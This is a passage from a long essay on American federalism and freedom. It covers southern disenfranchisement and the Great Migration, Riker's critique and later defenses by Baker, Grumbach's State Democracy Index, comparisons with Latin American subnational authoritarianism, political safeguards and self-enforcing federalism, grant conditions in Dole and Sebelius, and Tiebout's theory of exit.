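The Supreme Court mostly looked at the wording of these laws. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898) it upheld Mississippi's rules because they did not mention race and the defendant had not proved that officials applied them unfairly. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903) a Black Alabamian argued that the state's whole registration system was a fraud. The Court said that it could not add him to a fraudulent list and had no practical way to supervise Alabama's elections, so he would have to turn to the state or Congress. It struck down grandfather clauses in 1915, and Louisiana replaced its own with the understanding clause in 1921.

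Congress had the power to act but lacked the votes. The House passed a bill for national supervision of congressional elections in 1890, but senators blocked it, and in 1894 Congress repealed much of the existing law protecting voters. Some northern politicians had their own reasons not to challenge literacy tests. According to the teaching site History Matters, between 1889 and 1913 nine states outside the South made voters prove they could read English.

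State control of elections also gave the South's white voters extra power in the federal government, which was supposed to restrain them, and so helped them keep Black residents from voting. Southern states still received House seats and presidential electors for Black residents who could not vote. The Fourteenth Amendment provided for reducing the representation of states that denied men the vote, but Congress never applied the penalty. Southern Democrats, who rarely faced serious opponents, stayed in Congress long enough to chair its committees. The House passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and southern senators stopped all of them.

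### Leaving the South

About six million Black southerners moved to the North and West between 1910 and 1970, during the Great Migration. The share of Black Americans living in the South fell from about nine in ten to a little over half. They left for factory wages as well as for safety and the vote, so oppression does not account for the whole migration. Still, a family could move from Mississippi to Chicago without a visa, and Mississippi's voting and segregation laws did not apply to them there.

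This was an important difference from the 1850s, when the law of slavery still applied to people after they crossed state lines. *Federalism and Freedom* (2001) argues that refuge in another state requires national rules, including a right to travel and limits on how far each state's power reaches. Without these rules, an oppressed person might have no escape even in a federation with many governments.

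Migrants also gained influence in national politics. Chicago's voters sent Oscar De Priest to the House in 1928, the first Black member of Congress since 1901. But the North was a limited refuge. Property deeds and banks kept Black families out of many neighborhoods, and 38 people died in Chicago's race riot of 1919. Many people could not afford to leave the South or did not want to abandon their land and relatives, and migration did not restore the rights of those who stayed.

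National courts, national laws and a mass movement together ended legal segregation. The Supreme Court declared segregated public schools unconstitutional in 1954, and President Dwight Eisenhower sent soldiers to enforce desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957. But ten years after the ruling, only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. Protesters, most of them Black southerners, made segregation a national crisis through boycotts, sit-ins and marches. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned segregation in public accommodations, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which suspended literacy tests in much of the South. The 1965 law also let national examiners register voters, again bypassing uncooperative local officials, this time to protect people those officials had kept from voting.

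### Whether states' rights were only a cover

Slaveholders' conduct supports the charge that they valued state power only when it protected slavery. In 1850 they wanted national officers to overrule Massachusetts, and ten years later they claimed state sovereignty when they seceded. The records of Louisiana's 1898 convention show that delegates used the state's control of elections to secure white rule.

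But Wisconsin used nearly the same constitutional argument against slavery, and Massachusetts used a more modest one to greater effect. The argument could therefore be a pretext in one state and a real defense of liberty in another. Northern states also gave refuge to people escaping slavery. The national government of the 1850s favored slaveholders, and it would probably have returned many more people to slavery if it had also commanded every northern constable and jail.

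It is hard to say whether American slavery would have lasted as long under a single government. The British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, despite opposition from colonial planters. American slaveholders owed part of their national influence to federalism, because every slave state had two senators regardless of its population. They might have taken control of a unitary government, or they might have lacked the institutions that gave them influence.

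The case against federalism is stronger for the years after 1890. Southern states could disenfranchise Black citizens without persuading Congress to do so nationally. They only had to keep Congress from intervening. William Riker concluded in 1964 that an American who disapproved of racism should disapprove of federalism, and his conclusion fits this period better than the 1850s. But even in the 1850s, very few enslaved people reached refuge. By the highest of the usual estimates, fewer than one in a thousand escaped in a given year.

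## Riker's case against federalism in 1964, and the states' record since

William Riker gave his verdict on racism and federalism in the last line of *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance*, published in 1964, the year Congress passed the Civil Rights Act. Riker taught at the University of Rochester and, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Riker, William H* (2022), founded the branch of political science that uses mathematical models. He treated federalism as an arrangement that politicians adopt because they gain from it, and then asked who else gains. Critics of American federalism still use his answer. *Federalism and Class Struggle* (2023) quotes it while arguing that "states' rights" served as camouflage for slavery, segregation and the long backlash against civil rights.

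### Federations as bargains

Riker argued that federations begin as bargains between politicians, not as attempts to secure freedom. In his account, politicians who want to enlarge their country without conquest offer the leaders of smaller territories the chance to join and keep some powers. Wikisum's *Riker*, a set of graduate students' notes on his 1975 restatement of the theory, gives two conditions he thought every successful federation must meet. The politicians who propose the union must want to expand peacefully, usually to meet a threat or to prepare for expansion abroad, and those who accept it must want the same things enough to give up their independence.

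Riker used these conditions to explain why the West Indies Federation failed and why Singapore did not stay in Malaysia. He also predicted that the European Economic Community would not become a federation unless a significant threat appeared. The students' notes call this prediction "flat wrong" because European integration advanced after the Soviet threat had gone. That seems too harsh, since the European Union is still mostly a confederation. The notes' objection to his method is better. He looked for threats in federations that had already formed, but many threatened neighbors sign an alliance and stay separate, so finding a threat in every successful case does not show that threats produce federations.

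Even if the bargain theory is right, it proves little about whether federalism protects liberty. It gives a reason not to treat a federal constitution as evidence that its founders cared about freedom, but an institution built for one purpose can serve another. Hamilton and Madison wanted a union strong enough to fight wars, and Madison also thought its structure would protect rights. Riker therefore needed a separate argument about what federations do once they exist.

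### Britain and Brazil

Riker argued that federalism is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. Magazinnik summarizes the argument for MIT students in *Introduction to the American Political Process*: Britain was free under a centralized government, while Brazil was a federation under the dictatorship of Getúlio Vargas.

Brazil is a doubtful example because it was hardly a federation under Vargas, who ruled from 1930 to 1945. He replaced elected governors with his own appointees, and in 1937 his government burned the states' flags at a public ceremony. But Brazil's states had been powerful before 1930, and Vargas had governed one of them. Their power did not prevent the dictatorship, so the case at least shows that powerful states can fail to preserve a federation.

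Britain is a better example, and part of its history supports Riker's wider point about local majorities. From 1921 to 1972, Northern Ireland had its own parliament, which Protestants controlled. The ward system let Protestants run Londonderry, although most of its residents were Catholic. The British government was able to suspend that parliament in 1972 because Britain was a unitary state, but it had given Northern Ireland's Catholics little help for the previous fifty years.

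These cases show that a country can be free without being a federation and that a federation can be unfree, but federalism could still lower the risk of tyranny. Suppose dictators took over 20 of every 100 unitary countries and 10 of every 100 otherwise similar federations. Many unitary countries would be free and several federations would be dictatorships, yet federalism would have halved the risk. Testing whether federalism lowers the risk requires comparing many countries, not just two.

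Someone who makes the modest claim still has to explain how federalism lowers the risk. *Federalism and Freedom* argues that they cannot simply assume a national government is more inclined than a state to restrict liberty. Riker's main argument was that this assumption had been badly wrong in the United States.

### Who gains from a federal rule

Riker asked whose freedom federalism protects. He thought it could not be the national majority's, because federalism lets local opponents block what most of the country wants, as they did on civil rights. Minorities have more to gain, because federalism gives some of them a right to make policy in the places they control, even if they persuade no one elsewhere. Free speech and elections give a minority only a chance to make policy, if it can persuade enough other people.

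A group's control of state government matters more here than its size. In 1900 Black people were a majority of the population in Mississippi and South Carolina, but white politicians had taken away their votes. Southern whites therefore held the right to make policy, though they were a minority in the nation and in those two states.

Riker did not think that minority power was always bad. He proposed a way to decide, subject by subject, when federalism's extra protection for minorities makes sense:

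U + D + E ≤ 0

U is the gain from having one rule everywhere. A uniform rule is easier to obey and apply, helps trade between states, and prevents one state's choices from harming its neighbors. D is the cost of deciding centrally, which is high when many groups want different things. E is the cost of enforcing the decision, which is high when a minority is deeply attached to its own way of life. Riker counted both costs as negative numbers, so the formula favors leaving a subject to the states when the costs together equal or outweigh the gain.

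For example, suppose a uniform rule is worth 10 and reaching a national decision costs 3. If enforcement costs 4, the net benefit is 3, and the country should have one rule. If a determined region raises the cost of enforcement to 9, the net benefit is −2, and the states should decide for themselves.

The formula is a reasonable way to think about truck weights or professional licenses, but it gives strange results for segregation. White resistance made desegregation very expensive to enforce, so the harder segregationists fought, the more the formula favored leaving them alone. The harm to Black southerners also has no obvious place in the sum, because U counts effects that cross state lines and most of this harm occurred within states. One could include it by giving a national rule against segregation a very high value, but then a moral judgment about segregation decides the question and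 the arithmetic adds little.

Magazinnik's summary ends with the simpler alternative of judging federalism by the minority that benefits from it or by its outcomes. Riker's verdict follows directly from this test, since he saw southern whites who wanted to keep segregation as federalism's main beneficiaries in America.

Riker limited that verdict to the United States, and the result of his test varies among other federations. In Canada, French speakers are a minority nationally but a majority in Quebec, and they use the province's powers to protect their language. In Switzerland, the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden used their canton's autonomy to keep women from voting on cantonal matters until the country's highest court ordered the canton to let them vote in 1990. A critic of racism or sexism would have to judge each federation by who controls its states and how they use that power, and the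 judgment could change over time.

### How Riker's view changed

By 1969 Riker had a different criticism, that federalism had very little effect on policy or on how people are governed. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier book, because an institution that makes little difference cannot have done much to preserve segregation. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Flashback Friday*, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom replied in 1973 that Riker's view of government was too reductive, and offered a more dynamic account of political systems.

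American history supports Riker's 1964 view over his 1969 one, since Black families who left the South during the Great Migration came under very different laws. His 1969 claim is more plausible for ordinary policy, such as taxes or roads, in countries where people in different regions want similar things.

Riker also softened his verdict on American federalism later in life, after major civil rights reforms, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism. *The Development of American Federalism* (Riker 1987) collects work from 1954 to 1984, including parts of the 1964 book, and adds his new commentaries on it. Its single theme is the continuity of American federalism.

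Riker thought the federal system had stayed much the same, but a more favorable judgment still fits his original method of judging federalism by who benefits from it. The states still had their senators and most of their powers, but southern whites could no longer use them to maintain a nearly all-white electorate. When the worst beneficiaries of an institution lose what they gained from it, that method should produce a milder verdict. But the reforms were national laws, so the improvement supports a federalism in which the national government guarantees certain rights and the states make choices beyond them, not the version Riker had attacked.

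### Rights beyond the national minimum

Baker, a law professor at the University of Texas, defended this version in *Should Liberals Fear Federalism?* in 2002. Baker argued that national constitutional rights now set a minimum for every state, so state autonomy no longer even arguably protects racial discrimination. Americans already accept that free speech protects bad speakers, Baker noted, as when civil libertarians defended neo-Nazis who wanted to march in Skokie, Illinois, in 1977. States that are free to choose their own laws will likewise make some bad choices, but the Constitution forbids the worst of them.

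Riker worried that a few states could burden everyone else. His account neglects a danger that Baker described, which is that a majority of states can use Congress to impose its preferences on the rest. If most states set the drinking age at 21, for example, their representatives lose nothing by denying highway money to states that set it lower. Those states must then give up either their policy or the money.

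In a 1977 *Harvard Law Review* article, Justice William Brennan urged state judges to treat their own constitutions as independent sources of rights that could go beyond the national minimum. Brennan had helped the Supreme Court expand national rights in the 1960s, but by the mid-1970s he was often in dissent as newer justices interpreted those rights more narrowly. A state's highest court has the final word on what the state's constitution means, so the U.S. Supreme Court cannot reverse a ruling that rests on that constitution alone unless the result violates national law. Brennan still wanted national courts to protect rights. He described federalism as a double source of protection and complained that his colleagues were weakening the national half.

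State constitutions can require more than the national Constitution does. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Texas to keep a school funding system that gave poor districts much less money than rich ones. In 1989 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the state's system under the state constitution, in a case brought by the poor district whose parents had lost in 1973. Baker cites a 1982 New Jersey ruling that required the state to pay for poor women's medically necessary abortions, which the national Constitution did not.

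Vermont created civil unions for same-sex couples in 2000, and Baker reports that 179 of the first 263 couples came from other states. Most of these out-of-state couples went home to places that did not recognize their unions. Massachusetts went further in November 2003, when its highest court ruled, four to three, that the state's constitution barred it from denying marriage to same-sex couples. Same-sex weddings began there in May 2004, eleven years before the U.S. Supreme Court required every state to permit them.

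Most Americans opposed same-sex marriage at the time, so a national vote would probably have prevented it. The Massachusetts marriages depended on a national minority's right to make policy where it has local control, the feature of federalism that Riker had criticized. In 2004 and 2006, a majority of the House of Representatives voted for a constitutional amendment to ban same-sex marriage, but fell short of the required two-thirds. This supports Baker's argument that a state with unusual laws is safer if its opponents must amend the Constitution than if they can pass an ordinary law.

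The protection was incomplete even in Massachusetts, because the national government refused until 2013 to treat the couples as married for purposes such as income tax. About thirty other states used their autonomy to write bans on same-sex marriage into their constitutions. A gay couple in Mississippi gained little from the Massachusetts ruling unless they moved. Otherwise, they had to wait for a national court to rule. State constitutions tend to add the most protection where judges and voters already sympathize with the people who need it.

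### Grumbach's index of democracy in the states

A state could expand some rights while making it harder for voters to remove their rulers. In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (2022), the political scientist Jacob Grumbach therefore tried to measure how democratic each state's elections were. His State Democracy Index combines 51 indicators into a score for each state in each year from 2000 to 2018. The indicators include how strongly a state's district maps favor one party and how difficult the state makes it to register and vote.

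Grumbach then used the scores to test several explanations for why democracy improved or declined. His method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in states where something happened, such as a party taking control, with the change over the same period in states where it did not. If scores fell by five points in the first group and one point in the second, the estimated effect would be a four-point drop. This assumes that scores in both groups would otherwise have changed by about the same amount.

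Grumbach found that Republican control of a state's government greatly reduced its score, while close party competition, polarization and demographic change had little effect. He concluded that the causes probably lay more in the national party coalitions, and what the groups within them wanted, than in conditions inside each state.

In Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* (2023), Grumbach explained why national parties might have this effect. State politicians once had their own goals, which often differed from those of their party in Washington. Since the 1990s, national donors, activists and interest groups have invested heavily in state politics, which gives a state legislature more reason to rewrite election rules to benefit its whole party. His main example is North Carolina, where Republicans drew the congressional districts and in 2018 won 77 percent of the seats with 49.3 percent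 of the vote.

Grumbach accepts that Madison's double security has "a lot of merit", because states can resist a president who tries to take control of elections. But he objects that the same powers let a few states damage democracy for everyone, since their district maps help decide who controls Congress. He also says that today's problems are far smaller than those of the segregation era.

Some commentators object that the new voting restrictions matter less than critics claim, because several do not seem to lower average turnout. Grumbach replies that the laws still make voting harder without making elections more secure, and that turnout holds up partly because voters and activists work to overcome them. This is a good answer to the claim that the laws are harmless. But it means that the index partly measures rules rather than their effects, and the parties disagree about which rules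 are democratic. If an index gives higher scores for policies that Democrats favor, such as easier registration, Republican states will tend to score lower for that reason alone. The evidence on district maps is less open to this objection, because it compares a party's votes with its seats.

The period Grumbach studied may also affect the result. Republicans won many state legislatures in 2010, just before the states redrew their districts, so they had more chances than Democrats to draw unfair maps. Grumbach's later essay reports early estimates that the maps drawn after the 2020 census were more balanced nationally, with Democrats gerrymandering Nevada and Republicans gerrymandering Ohio. In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew their state's map to gain as many as five House seats, and California's voters approved a Democratic map meant to cancel the gain. The index gives good reason to think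 that Republican control weakened electoral democracy in many states between 2000 and 2018, but it cannot show that only one party would do this, and Democrats ran the undemocratic southern states of the segregation era.

State constitutions have sometimes corrected these problems, but not reliably. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that federal courts could not hear claims that a district map unfairly favors a party. In February 2022, North Carolina's supreme court ruled that the state constitution forbade such maps. Republicans won a majority on that court in November, and the new majority reversed the ruling in April 2023. The state elected seven Republicans and seven Democrats to the U.S. House in 2022, and ten Republicans and four Democrats in 2024.

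Ohio's voters had another remedy, the ballot initiative. In October 2023, Grumbach listed Ohio among the states that had passed strict abortion laws even though most of their residents supported abortion rights. A few weeks later, Ohio's voters used an initiative to add a right to abortion to the state constitution. Texas and Georgia do not allow citizens to start such a vote.

### The comparison with Latin America

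Since the early 1990s, scholars of Latin America have studied subnational authoritarianism, meaning undemocratic rule in a state or province of a country that is democratic nationally. Some of them later studied the United States and found that its institutions did less to prevent such rule than those of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico.

Undemocratic governors in these countries have manipulated districts and election commissions, but they have generally not changed the law to stop people from voting, partly because of mandatory voting and partly because some governors can buy votes cheaply. These governors have also come from the left, the right and the center, which makes it hard for them to coordinate. American restrictions have come mostly from one party at a time, so they can have a larger combined effect nationally.

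Opposition to a governor often begins in cities. The political scientist Edward Gibson found that in 15 of 18 Mexican states where an opposition party won the governorship between 1997 and 2010, it had first held the mayor's office in a major city. Brazil's 1988 constitution gave municipalities a status separate from their states. This let them work directly with the national government and made voters less dependent on governors. American cities have much less protection, because a state can usually override their laws. In 2021, for example, Texas restricted its counties' power to expand voting options after Houston's county and others had discussed doing so.

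The national governments of Argentina and Mexico can also suspend a state or provincial government, and presidents have used this power to remove authoritarian governors. The results have been mixed. Sometimes the successor was equally authoritarian, and some presidents found such governors useful allies. An American president can send troops to enforce a court order, as Eisenhower did in Little Rock, but cannot dismiss a governor.

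The largest difference is who runs national elections. National authorities run them in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and no country gives its states as much control over them as the United States does. A Mexican governor who abuses power at home cannot decide who may vote for president, as Southern state governments in the United States did for decades. American states still draw House districts and decide how to choose presidential electors.

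These comparisons make a strong case that the United States protects people poorly from their own states. They do not show that it should copy Latin America, because the same national powers would be dangerous under an authoritarian president. A president who could dismiss an abusive governor could also dismiss one who was resisting an abuse, and a national election agency would be a single target for anyone trying to rig a presidential election. An independent national agency runs Canada's elections, which lowers the risk of rigging as long as the agency stays independent.

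It is also hard for an American state to become a closed authoritarian regime like those that have survived in some Latin American provinces. National agencies operate in all fifty states, and goods and people move easily between states. Both major parties compete across the country, so a governor cannot easily shut out national politics. If one party controlled both the state and Washington, much of this protection would be lost, and the party could choose to leave an undemocratic governor alone, as Congress left the South alone after 1890.

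## What keeps state power in place: answers since 1954

Even when a constitution assigns a power to the states, national officials have little reason to leave it alone unless they would suffer for taking it. They usually have more money and force than any single state, and they choose the judges who settle disputes over the division of power. Madison expected the state legislatures to deter encroachment by sounding the alarm together, but in 1798 most of them declined to do so. Yet American states still write most of the law on crime, schools, property, contracts and families. Since the 1950s, lawyers and political scientists have tried to explain why.

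### The states' part in choosing the national government

In 1954 the legal scholar Herbert Wechsler argued that the states are safe because they help make up the national government. He called these protections the "political safeguards" of federalism, meaning the elections and institutions, other than courts, that limit national power. Every state has two senators whatever its population, and Wechsler wrote that the Senate "cannot fail to function as the guardian of state interests as ..." (quoted in Baker 2001, *Putting the Safeguards Back into the Political Safeguards of Federalism*). State legislatures draw House districts and set voters' qualifications, and a presidential candidate has to win electors state by state. Wechsler concluded that the Supreme Court's case for overruling Congress was weakest when it did so to protect the states.

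The Court adopted a version of this argument in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), which concerned national wage and overtime rules for a city's transit workers. The five-to-four decision overruled a 1976 case that had barred Congress from applying such rules to the "traditional governmental functions" of states and cities, such as police and fire protection. The encyclopedia entry *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority 469 U.S. 528 (1985)* attributes the reversal to Justice Harry Blackmun, who had changed his vote and wrote the new opinion. Blackmun reasoned that the states could protect themselves in national politics, citing the large grants and the exemptions from regulation they had won from Congress. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, said that the Court "surveys the battle scene of federalism, and sounds a retreat", according to the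 Center for the Study of Federalism's *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority*. The Court later limited Congress in other cases, striking down a national ban on guns near schools in 1995 and ruling for the sheriffs in *Printz* two years later, but it has never overruled *Garcia*.

The school gun law illustrates what Wechsler missed. More than forty states already had such a law when Congress passed its own, and Baker found no evidence that the state laws were failing. Baker thought the most likely explanation was that members of Congress wanted some of the credit.

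The law professor Larry Kramer had described the same motive in *Understanding Federalism* (1994). Members of Congress and state officials compete for the gratitude of the same voters, so a senator who cares about Kansans may prefer to serve them through a national agency. That helps the people of Kansas but leaves their state government with less to do. Wechsler had assumed that representation by state, which protects local interests, would also protect state governments.

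State legislatures chose senators until 1913, but Kramer shows that the protection this gave the states had faded long before then. Legislatures could not recall senators during their six-year terms, so their instructions were hard to enforce. Andrew Jackson's allies then overused instructions, getting friendly legislatures to send humiliating ones to push opposing senators to resign, and by 1860 instructions no longer mattered. Parties began to endorse Senate candidates at conventions, and later in primaries, so many legislators just ratified a choice that others had made.

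### Parties as the link

Kramer's own answer, in *Putting the Politics Back Into the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2000), was that political parties keep state power in place. He argued that the founders had counted on a permanent antagonism between state and national politicians. Nobody foresaw that parties would weaken that antagonism, or that they would give the states a different kind of influence by tying the two groups' careers together.

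From Jackson's time until the late 1950s, a candidate for Congress or the presidency needed people to knock on doors, hand out pamphlets and stage rallies. Hardly any national organization existed to provide them, but state and local parties could, because they controlled public jobs and helped poor families find work, food and shelter. A member of Congress who had won with their help, and would need it again, had good reason to listen when a governor objected to a bill. American parties also cared more about winning than about any program, so a governor and a senator who disagreed about policy still expected to campaign for each other.

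Kramer's main historical example is the Civil War, when the Confederacy had no parties. Its governors held back troops and munitions, granted exemptions from service and treated the Confederate government as a rival, while the North's governors, almost all Republicans, worked with Lincoln. The comparison is good evidence that parties bind state and national governments together, but weaker evidence that they protect the states, since cooperation in the North produced an enormous growth of national power, as Kramer concedes.

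Riker had already argued more broadly, in his 1964 book, that the party system, more than the constitution, determines how centralized a federation is. If national leaders decide who may run for governor, governors will obey them whatever powers the constitution reserves to the states, as happened later under ruling parties in Russia and Venezuela. When state party organizations choose their own candidates and national leaders need their help, the leaders have to bargain with them. On this view, American federalism lasted because national leaders had little control over their parties.

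Baker objects that a party is a poor foundation for a constitutional protection. Parties are not part of the Constitution, and changes in campaign finance or primary rules can alter them unpredictably. If the states' safety depended on one kind of party, judges would have to preserve that kind, and Baker sees no reason why they would do this better than they protect the states directly.

### When parties become national

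The parties were changing while Kramer wrote. Television, direct mail and paid consultants let candidates campaign without local volunteers, and the national committees modernized before most state parties did. Political action committees gave $151 million to congressional candidates in 1990. Kramer thought it was too soon to tell whether the states would lose their influence, because state parties had begun to catch up.

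Later work is less hopeful. *The Campaign Finance Safeguards of Federalism* argues that outside spending after *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that freed corporations and unions to spend on elections, drowns out the people who press state governments' interests in Washington. Grumbach's book *Laboratories against Democracy* describes how, over half a century, both parties changed from loose networks into coordinated teams of activists, organizations and candidates. In an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, the legal scholar Jim Gardner points out that influence runs through a party in both directions. A state can object to a national policy only if its politics is independent enough to produce a different position.

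This weakens both Wechsler's account and Kramer's. A senator who votes with the national party does not protect the state's government, and a governor whose donors and primary voters follow national politics has less leverage and less desire to bargain.

But partisanship also gives some states a motive to resist that they might otherwise lack. In *Partisan Federalism* (2014), Bulman-Pozen argues that competition between polarized parties leads state officials to demand autonomy, pass laws that the national government has rejected and fight national programs from within. The president's opponents usually govern many states. In early 2025 Republicans held 27 governorships and Democrats 23, so a president of either party would have faced at least 23 governors from the other.

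But states that resist for partisan reasons have few allies in Washington, because states whose allies hold power there have little reason to object. Kramer's mechanism needed politicians who both disagreed with federal policy and had access to the people making it. Partisan resistance also stops when the presidency changes hands, and officials who defended state power may then attack it.

Kramer identified a second link that depends less on parties. State officials run so many national programs that Congress, in his view, could neither abandon the programs nor "fire" the states and replace them with national staff. Gerken's *The Loyal Opposition* (2014) calls this influence "the power of the servant" and argues that it has outlasted the states' old claims to sovereignty. Kramer admitted that the states' influence varied by subject. Washington had bypassed them in workplace safety but still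 needed them for housing and welfare.

### Federalism as a rule that enforces itself

The political scientist Barry Weingast argued that a limit on rulers lasts only if rulers find it in their interest to obey, and that they will if they expect people to act together against a violation. His argument does not assume any particular institution. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the policing of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens, and the same reasoning applies to states.

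Suppose two states, A and B, each hold 8 units of whatever they value. The national government breaks the constitutional bargain and takes 2 from each. Resisting costs a state 1, and resistance succeeds only if both states join, in which case it undoes everything the national government did. The middle column of the table gives the results. The right-hand column covers a different violation, in which the national government takes 2 from A and pays 1 of it to B. (The numbers are invented.)

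| What the states do | 2 taken from each | 2 taken from A, 1 paid to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both resist | A 7, B 7 | A 7, B 7 |
| Both yield | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 9 |
| Only A resists | A 5, B 6 | A 5, B 9 |
| Only B resists | A 6, B 5 | A 6, B 8 |

When the national government takes from both states, there are two stable results. If each state expects the other to resist, both resist, because resisting leaves each with 7 and yielding would leave it with 6. If each expects the other to yield, both yield, because resisting alone would leave a state with 5. Both states prefer the first result, but doubt about each other can be enough to lead them to the second.

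The divided attack is much harder to stop. B gets 9 by standing aside, more than it could get by resisting, whatever A does. A expects this and yields. The national government keeps only 1 unit instead of 4, but it runs no risk. The government hardly needs the bribe, since without it B would still keep 8 by ignoring the attack on A and only 7 by helping.

B might still help if the game is repeated. If a joint defense now would deter all later attacks, while abandoning A would lead A to abandon B in turn, then B gains 2 today by standing aside but loses 2 in every later round. In a game with no fixed end, the later losses outweigh today's gain if B values each round at more than half as much as the one before. A state that expects its own party to control the national government indefinitely does not fear these losses, so regular changes of national power help keep the states united.

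A written constitution can help too, by defining in advance for every state what counts as a violation. Rui de Figueiredo and Weingast made this point in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, drafted in 1997 and published in 2005. Every state would recognize the dismissal of an elected governor as a violation, but states constantly disagree about how far Congress may regulate commerce. States cannot coordinate while they disagree about whether anything is wrong, as they did over the Sedition Act, so the gradual encroachment that Brutus feared is hard to stop.

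De Figueiredo and Weingast also explain why states accept a powerful center. In a simple example, ten states can each pay 1 toward a common defense, and every payment produces benefits worth 2, shared equally. If all pay, each ends up 1 ahead. But a state gets back only 0.2 from its own payment, so each would rather let the others pay, and the states may need a central authority to punish those that don't pay. An authority strong enough to do that can also encroach on the states. In the 1997 draft, the center takes more when the states would lose more by leaving, and it takes more from some states than from others. American states have had no realistic way to leave since 1865, so by this reasoning they have to rely heavily on other protections.

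### Why one safeguard is not enough

The political scientist Jenna Bednar argued in *The Robust Federation* (2009) that a federation needs several overlapping safeguards, each of which works against some violations but not others. Joint retaliation by the states is so damaging that they cannot credibly threaten it over a small encroachment. Courts can deal with small encroachments, but they depend on others to enforce their rulings. Voters can remove officials, but a vote for a senator combines the voter's views on what should be done with views on which government should do it. Bednar therefore gave judges a larger role than Wechsler or Kramer did. Repeated mild penalties can stop small violations before they grow so large that only a constitutional crisis could reverse them.

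Overlapping safeguards help more when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss 40 percent of violations and their failures are unrelated, only 6.4 percent of violations will get past all three. But if one disciplined party controls the presidency, Congress and most state legislatures and has picked the judges, the safeguards may all miss the same violations, and the share that gets past all three could be close to 40 percent.

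### Money with conditions

A state that depends on national money can lose its freedom to act while keeping all its legal powers. American states get about a third of their revenue from national grants. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which governed from 1929 to 2000, used this kind of dependence to stay in power. Towns that elected its opponents could expect less money, so even voters who disliked the party had reason to support it.

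American courts have long let Congress attach conditions to grants. In 1937 the Supreme Court upheld a national payroll tax that largely spared employers who paid into a state unemployment fund. Opponents said the tax drove state legislatures "under the whip of economic pressure", a phrase from the ruling that Seidman quotes in *Depoliticizing Federalism*. Justice Benjamin Cardozo answered that many states had wanted such funds and held back only because they feared losing business to their neighbors.

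The modern test for conditional spending comes from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the transportation secretary to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and South Dakota let people buy weak beer at 19. The Court upheld the law. It held that the spending must serve the general welfare, Congress must state the condition clearly, the condition should relate to the purpose of the money, and it must not require anything the Constitution forbids. The offer also must not amount to compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget, which the Court considered mild encouragement.

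Baker's example of most states using Congress against the rest comes from this law. The law has the same structure as the divided attack in the game, because a state whose drinking age was already 21 would have gained nothing by defending South Dakota.

The Court first found a grant condition coercive in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). President Barack Obama's Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health program for poor people that states run with mostly national money. A state that refused the expansion could lose all its existing Medicaid funds, typically more than 10 percent of its budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head". The Court let Congress offer money for the expansion but not take existing funds from states that refused it. In 2025, ten states still had not accepted the expansion. The ruling protected their power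 to decide, but it also left many of their poorest residents uninsured.

During that dispute, people's views of state power mostly followed their views of the Act. Seidman offered to buy lunch for anyone who could name a person who liked the Act as policy but thought it unconstitutional, and no one had claimed the lunch when the article went to press. The Medicaid ruling is a partial exception, because Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, both appointed by Democratic presidents, joined the finding of coercion.

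The Court has not said at what share of a state's budget, between half a percent and 10 percent, pressure becomes compulsion. Most disputes since 2025 have concerned a different part of the test, because the president's officials, rather than Congress, wrote the conditions. In June 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the Transportation Department from requiring twenty states to help with immigration enforcement in return for transport grants. The administration has also tried to use broadband funds against state AI laws. A state that wins such a case can still lose the money, because Congress can reduce or end a grant for every state at once.

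## Leaving as a protection: exit and foot voting since 1956

A state's secure powers do little to help residents it mistreats, but those residents can move to another state without first winning a lawsuit or an election. Since the 1950s, economists and legal scholars have tried to work out how much the ability to leave protects both the people who move and the people who stay.

### Moving as a way of choosing a government

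Before Charles Tiebout published *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), economists had shown that no market would provide the right amount of a public good like national defense, which protects people whether or not they pay. Anyone asked what it is worth to them has a reason to understate the figure and let others pay. Tiebout accepted this for national spending but not for local spending. A family moving to the suburbs compares schools, parks, policing and taxes, and its choice of town reveals what it wants, much as buying something in a shop does.

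Tiebout's model makes seven assumptions:

- People can move freely and will go wherever the services and taxes suit them best.
- They know how communities differ.
- They have many communities to choose from.
- Jobs do not tie them to a place. Tiebout suggested imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
- One community's services neither help nor harm its neighbors.
- Each community has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident, because something such as land is limited.
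- Communities below their ideal size try to attract residents, those above it try to lose them, and those at it try to stay there.

Tiebout used a beach to illustrate why a town's size is limited. If 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach, a town with 600 yards cannot take twice as many people. Latecomers have to settle for the most similar town available, so the system works better when there are more similar towns. Tiebout knew that nobody is perfectly mobile, and he thought his argument applied to states "with less force" than to towns.

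Tiebout was explaining how people get the services they prefer, not how they escape oppression. His model even requires towns to control who moves in, and he mentioned zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors" as ways to hold a population steady. In 1956, white American suburbs used both to keep Black families out, so the people with the most reason to move often had few places to go.

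In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to bad government, leaving ("exit") and staying to object ("voice"). Loyalty stops people from leaving at the first disappointment and gives them a reason to complain instead. Hirschman worried that easy exit could weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway, for example, lost freight to trucks for years without improving. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, which left few people to demand changes, and public money covered the losses. A state could likewise lose its most determined critics, and its rulers might welcome their departure.

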